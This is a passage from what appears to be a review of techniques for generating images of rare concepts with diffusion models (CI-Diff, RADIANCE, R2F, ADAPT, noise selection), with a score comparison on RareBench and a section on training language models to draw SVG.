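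CI-Diff, from July 2026, needs no relative. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, criticise R2F for bringing in features of the relative that nobody asked for, and report that its horned pelican had the horns but a distorted shape. CI-Diff keeps the noun and removes the attribute. For "a hairy octopus", the generator predicts at each step what noise to remove given that prompt, and again given "an octopus". The difference between the two predictions represents the hair, and the program adds five times that difference to the normal prediction:

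prediction = s × ε(hairy octopus) + (1 − s) × ε(no prompt) + 5 × [ε(hairy octopus) − ε(octopus)]

Here ε is the predicted noise. The first two terms are standard guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a prompt by a factor s. Too much hair can destroy the octopus's shape, so the program also generates an ordinary octopus, extracts its outline and uses it as a constraint for most of the process.

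The researchers describe the subtraction as isolating the cause of the rare attribute. When they replaced "an octopus" with an empty prompt or an irrelevant one, "a car", the results were still better than with the generator alone, though "an octopus" did best. With an empty prompt, the formula reduces to standard guidance with s raised by 5. Some of CI-Diff's gain therefore probably comes from the outline and from following the whole prompt more strongly, rather than from separating the hair from the octopus.

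### Using reference pictures

A diffusion model's output depends partly on the random noise it starts from. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, used this to draw rare concepts. They attribute failures on these concepts to the long tail of the training data. In their account, training covers much less of the possible noise for a rare concept than for a common one, so most random starts produce poor images of it. Their method uses a few real pictures of the concept to choose a start from which the unchanged generator draws it correctly. The method also helped with the palms of hands, which are common but have a structure that generators of the time often got wrong.

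This repair is the closest to the shoebill case because it concerns single rare concepts instead of odd attributes on familiar objects. It is weaker evidence of hidden ability than the methods that change only the prompt, because the starting noise consists of thousands of numbers, and choosing it with the help of real photographs may pass on some information about how the bird looks. The reference pictures for the kakapo poster may have done the same.

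*RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) avoids this problem by generating its own reference pictures, one of the object alone and one of the attribute alone, for example a rock and something zebra-striped. At every step the program estimates the finished picture and uses CLIP to compare this estimate with both references. If the picture is becoming less like the attribute early in the process, the program strengthens the influence of the attribute's reference and gives the object's reference a negative weight, which pushes the picture away from it. If the picture is becoming less like the object, the program does the reverse.

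The researchers chose balance as the goal because high similarity to both references can mean that a picture failed to combine the two things. In one of their examples, a picture scored high on both because it showed them side by side, with no stripes on the rock.

### Comparing the scores

The table gives average scores across RareBench's eight categories. The papers on R2F, ADAPT and RADIANCE used the same scoring method. The CI-Diff paper used a different one, so its scores can't be compared with the others.

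| Method | Base generator | Generator alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2F | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 61.5 | 75.7 |
| ADAPT | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 61.5 | 83.1 |
| R2F | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 81.7 |
| RADIANCE | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| CI-Diff (own scoring) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79.1 | 88.4 |

The newer generator alone scored as well as the older one with R2F, so Stability AI's changes between the versions helped about as much as R2F did. RADIANCE's lead over ADAPT is also small, given that RADIANCE started from a much better generator.

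R2F's measured gain depends heavily on the judge. In Jiang and colleagues' scoring, R2F raised Stable Diffusion 3.0's score only from 73.6 to 75.1, and lowered it on shapes and relations. Their human raters found a gain of 3.5 points. R2F's benefit is therefore probably real but smaller than the 14 points originally reported.

Some of the settings may also be tuned too closely to the test. The CI-Diff and RADIANCE papers each report scores for different values of a key setting, and each method uses the value that scored best on RareBench itself. ADAPT's output is sensitive to its threshold. For one complicated prompt about a koala, a threshold of 0.025 produced the whole animal, 0.02 produced no koala and 0.03 produced only its head.

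How much a repair achieves depends on the generator. RADIANCE raised the score of the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 33.9 to 44.0, well below Stable Diffusion 3.0's score without any repair. This is consistent with the idea that repairs can bring out what a model has learned but can't make up for what it hasn't.

### What the repairs cannot do

R2F and RADIANCE both scored lowest on two objects in a relation, where RADIANCE did slightly worse than R2F. Ni and colleagues write that the layout still depends mostly on the base generator. An extension of R2F assigns each object its own region of the picture. This helps when the regions are separate, but when they overlap, as they would for a pelican on a bicycle, the boundaries blur and details disappear. These results don't contradict Soiffer and colleagues' conjecture that no technique applied after training can efficiently solve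 such problems.

These methods also depend on visible features. All the attributes in RareBench are visible, such as horns, stripes, glass or yawning. R2F needs a more common thing with the same attribute, CI-Diff needs an object with an outline, and RADIANCE needs a picture of the attribute alone. An abstract concept such as regret provides none of these, and RareBench has no category for abstract concepts. It also doesn't test objects that are themselves rare in the generator's training data. A hairy frog is a rare combination of common things, so success in drawing one is weak evidence that a generator can draw a shoebill.

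None of these methods carries over directly to a language model that draws by writing code, because it doesn't build a picture by removing noise. The nearest equivalent is repeated feedback, which brought GPT-3.5's drawings close to GPT-4's without giving GPT-3.5 new information. As with the methods above, the model could do better than its first attempt.

### Training language models to draw

Language models can also learn to draw through reinforcement learning, which needs no correct drawings to copy. In the version Chen and colleagues used, the model writes SVG code for a caption, a program renders the code as a picture, and other models score how well the picture matches the caption. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

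The drawings gained parts because training favours higher scores, and a motorcycle with all its parts in the right places scores higher than a cruder one. Nobody showed the model how to draw a motorcycle. Much of the improvement probably came from knowledge it already had, such as that a motorcycle has handlebars, a seat and an exhaust. Some visual knowledge may also have come from the scores, because the scoring models learned from pictures.

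CLIP and similar models do worse on rare concepts and often miss errors in how parts are arranged, so their scores are less reliable for drawings of rare subjects. A language model trained on these scores would get a clear signal that a bicycle needs two wheels, but a weak one that a pelican's legs belong on either side of the frame or that a shoebill's bill is the wrong shape.

Supplying drawings is the more direct way to add coverage. SVGen built a dataset of a million SVG drawings for training language models. The benefit may not spread to categories outside the training data, however. A sketching agent from March 2026 mostly failed when asked for such categories, or drew the nearest category it had trained on. For example, such an agent would draw a heron when asked for an unfamiliar wading bird. Small diffusion models made similar mistakes, and one drew small triangles instead of small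 circles.

The two results may differ because of the models' earlier training. Chen and colleagues started from a language model trained on text about a very wide range of things, so training on some captions could improve its drawings of others. Training that teaches a fixed list of categories has less prior knowledge to build on. Even for a general language model, though, the known gains are mostly on ordinary subjects. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, tested their small model on drawings from a collection full of icons and logos.

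Extra training on recognition has also had mixed results. Qu and Xie's extra training of CLIP helped mainly with the kind of edited photograph used in that training. In controlled experiments, training on more combinations improved results on the combinations left out, provided that each part had appeared somewhere in training. Training on other birds and vehicles should therefore help with a pelican on a bicycle, but much less with a bird whose appearance the model has never learned. For that bird, the model needs pictures, a good description, or more training on the few examples already in the data. The last of these helped with bird species in Liang and colleagues' experiment.
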